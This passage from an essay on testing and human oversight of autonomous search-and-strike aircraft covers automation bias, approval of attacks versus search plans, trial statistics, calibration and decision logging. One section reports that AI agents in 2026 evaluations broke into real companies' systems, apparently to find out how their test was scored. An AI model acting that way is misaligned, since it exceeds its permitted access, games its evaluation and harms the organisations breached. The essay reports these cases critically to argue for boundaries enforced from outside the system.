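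Students have less at stake than soldiers, but a larger study suggests that overreliance on AI doesn't simply fall with experience. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended slightly to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Because the study compared different people instead of training them, it can't show what a course would do. But it is a reason to test operators after a short introduction to the software instead of assuming that the introduction has made them more critical.

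Time pressure makes independent checking harder. On 23 March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the system had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed, but they believed a missile was coming at them.

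The Department of Defense requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the system's status and a clear indication of which actions the operator and the system will each perform. This is necessary, but a screen can meet all of it and still show only the three most convincing photographs. For the circling aircraft, a reviewer could ask for these additions:

- The operator gives an opinion on the unlabelled photographs before seeing the software's probability.
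- The screen shows the view that counts most strongly against a launcher, and says how many views there were.
- It marks what the aircraft hasn't looked at, such as the yard behind the vehicle.
- The question is "What is this?" and not "Confirm launcher?"

Supervisors can also mix photographs of vehicles known to be lorries into exercises to see how often operators approve them. It may be most useful to ask operators something they can't learn from a photograph, such as who uses the street. An operator who knows that a building firm uses it has evidence that doesn't depend on the camera, but will mention it only if the screen allows an answer other than yes or no.

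### Approving each attack or approving the search

A person can approve each attack, or approve the plan by which the aircraft searches. Approving each attack lets somebody see the particular vehicle, and whatever is beside it, at the time. But by then the aircraft has already chosen what evidence to collect, and any low pass that frightened people in the street has already happened. There may also be too many requests to review properly. If one operator handles twelve aircraft and each sends ten requests an hour, the operator has 30 seconds for each request.

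Approval of the search plan happens earlier, when there is time to think and consult others. It covers the harm done by the search itself, and it can expose errors that no single request would reveal. Suppose the estate has 40 lorries and one launcher, and the plan is to request permission to fire after positive results from two different sides. If the error rates are 10% and independent, each flight will produce on average 0.81 requests about the launcher and 0.4 about lorries. One request in three will therefore concern a lorry, although every request will reach the operator with two positive results. A planner with an estimate of the traffic can calculate this in advance, but an operator who sees one vehicle at a time is unlikely to notice it.

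However, the person who approves a plan at 5 a.m. doesn't know which vehicle the aircraft will find, or whether a family will be standing behind it. When this aircraft is over an estate that people use, approving the plan therefore can't replace approving the attack. Approving the attack can't replace approving the plan either, because an operator with 30 seconds can't reconstruct how the aircraft obtained its evidence. If resources allow only a limited number of careful decisions, the commander should reduce the number of aircraft or the search area until the operator has enough time for each request.

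Approving only the plan is easier to defend when the machine has few choices and no civilians are present, as when a ship's gun fires at incoming missiles. In that case, there may be no time to approve each shot, and the machine has little influence over what evidence it gathers.

### Why recorded footage is not enough

Engineers usually test recognition software on recorded images whose contents they know. This works if the software only has to identify what is in the picture. It can't fully test software that chooses its own views, because the recording contains only the views from an earlier aircraft's route. If that aircraft stayed south of a vehicle and the new software would have flown to the north side, engineers can't tell what the camera would have recorded there or what the software would have done next.

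Testers can partly correct for this by giving more weight to recorded flights in which the earlier aircraft made the same choices as the new software would. If the earlier aircraft flew north in 10% of such situations and the new software always would, each of those flights counts ten times. But if the new software makes three such choices in a row, only one recorded flight in 1,000 will match, so an archive of 3,000 flights would contain about three matches. If the earlier aircraft never flew north, weighting can't help, because the archive has no data on what they would have observed there.

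Recorded footage is still a good way to measure how often the software mistakes a lorry for a launcher from a given angle, and to check that an update hasn't made this worse. To test the search itself, engineers need closed-loop trials, in which the system's choice changes what it sees next. A simulator can run thousands of these cheaply, but the results depend on its makers' assumptions. If simulated lorry drivers always carry on calmly when an aircraft descends, descending will seem harmless. Trials with real vehicles on a range can expose some of these errors, although volunteers who know the aircraft is unarmed won't react as frightened people would.

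Trials of awkward situations are often the most informative. Testers could put a mobile crane on the estate, have the vehicle leave at 6:59, cut the radio link just after a positive result, or let the fuel run low to see whether the attack threshold moves. The Department of Defense requires weapons to work "against adaptive adversaries" and requires testers to analyse unanticipated behaviour that emerges in use. For a system that chooses its views, this means the people playing the opponent should be free to rearrange the scene after watching several flights, because a fixed set of decoys would test only whether the software can handle those decoys.

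### How many trials are enough

Suppose the aircraft meets 300 lorries in trials and attacks none. The rate of wrong attacks could still be above zero. If p is that rate and n is the number of lorries, the chance of no wrong attacks is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the trials cannot rule out at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. For 300 lorries it is about 1%. Testers would need about 3,000 lorries, with none attacked, to lower it to 0.1%.

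| Result of the trials | Highest rate of wrong attacks not ruled out |
|---|---|
| None in 300 | 1.0% |
| One in 300 | 1.6% |
| None in 3,000 | 0.1% |
| None in 300, but with only six different lorries | Up to 39% |

The last row shows what happens if the trials aren't independent. If testers flew past the same six lorries 50 times each, and the software always treats a given lorry in the same way, they have run only six trials. The count must also include only encounters with lorries, not with other vehicles. In a test area where one vehicle in ten is a lorry, the aircraft has to meet 3,000 vehicles to encounter 300 lorries.

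A clean result also means less if the developer repeated the test until one came up. If the true rate is 1%, a run of 300 lorries will be clean about 5% of the time. A developer who makes a trivial change after each failure and starts again has about a 40% chance of at least one clean run within ten attempts. The reviewer should therefore ask for the results of every run, including the failures.

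None of these figures applies when an opponent looks for cases where the software fails, because such an opponent deliberately makes the trials unrepresentative. Trials also cannot establish that a disaster is rare enough, since showing that the aircraft crosses a forbidden border less than once in 10,000 flights would take about 30,000 flights without a crossing. For limits like that one, engineers should rely mainly on a simple mechanism they can inspect, and use trials to look for faults in it.

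Three thousand closed-loop trials of 20 minutes each would take 1,000 hours of flying, so much of the testing will have to take place in simulators that have been checked against real flights. This work requires independent testers with funding. Liang reports that the Senate draft would make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for confirming that these weapons function as expected, while the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The Pentagon is also moving quickly. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a push in December 2026 to set up a new command for autonomous warfare.

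### Agents that went outside their tests

Tests can also fail because the system being tested acts outside their limits. In July 2026, during an evaluation of hacking skills, AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main aim seemed to be to find out how the test was scored. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. These agents ran on general-purpose language models with wide access to computers. A camera controller with ten permitted actions could not do anything similar, so the incidents do not show how often a weapon would leave its search area. Two lessons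 still apply to weapons. A boundary needs to be enforced from outside the system, and information about the test can be useful to a system that is trying to score well. A weapon whose planner uses a general-purpose model, or can search networks and databases, would be much closer to these cases.

### What to ask, record and measure

Reviewers can start with the 565 questions in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (2021), published by the American research organisation CNA. CNA drew them from documents by both supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons and grouped them into 13 categories of risk. The list's breadth makes it harder to overlook a whole subject, but a developer can answer a general question about uncertainty with a general assurance. The reviewer should turn each relevant question into a requirement that the system could fail. For example, "Can the system tell when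 it doesn't know?" could become "Shown 100 mobile cranes, it refers at least 95 to the operator and attacks none."

To check such requirements in use, the aircraft has to keep a record of each decision. According to Liang, the Senate draft would require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of target selection could still leave out the looks that the software decided against, which are often the ones an investigator needs. For each look, the log should therefore include:

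- the belief before and after it;
- the other actions available, and the value the software gave to each;
- the aircraft's position and height, and any emission;
- what the operator saw, how long the answer took and what it was;
- the reason the search stopped.

From these logs, reviewers can calculate a few measures and compare them between trials and operations.

| Measure | What could be wrong |
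|---|---|
| Share of vehicles rated at 0.9 or more that really were launchers | The stated probabilities are too high |
| The same share, by number of looks | Extra looks add confidence but not accuracy |
| Looks per decision, by fuel remaining | The weapon becomes less careful near the end of its flight |
| Share of operators' answers that differ from the software's | If it is close to zero, operators may be approving automatically |
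| Actions outside the limits, completed or blocked | The planner is pressing against its limits |

The last measure should include blocked actions because they give early warning. If the checking program stops the aircraft from descending over houses 40 times in one flight, nobody has come to harm, but the planner evidently assigns a high value to the view from lower down, and only the checking program is preventing the descent.

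Testing calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual results, takes more data than people may expect. If software gives each of 100 vehicles a 0.99 probability of being a launcher, about one should be a lorry. But software that was right only 97% of the time would also produce one lorry or none about one time in five, so a good result on 100 vehicles is weak evidence of calibration. In operations, investigators also tend to learn what a vehicle was only if the aircraft attacked it. The vehicles it spared drive away, and nobody counts how many were launchers and how many were lorries. To fill that gap, a commander would have to send something to follow a sample of the spared vehicles, which is itself an information action and needs a row in the table.
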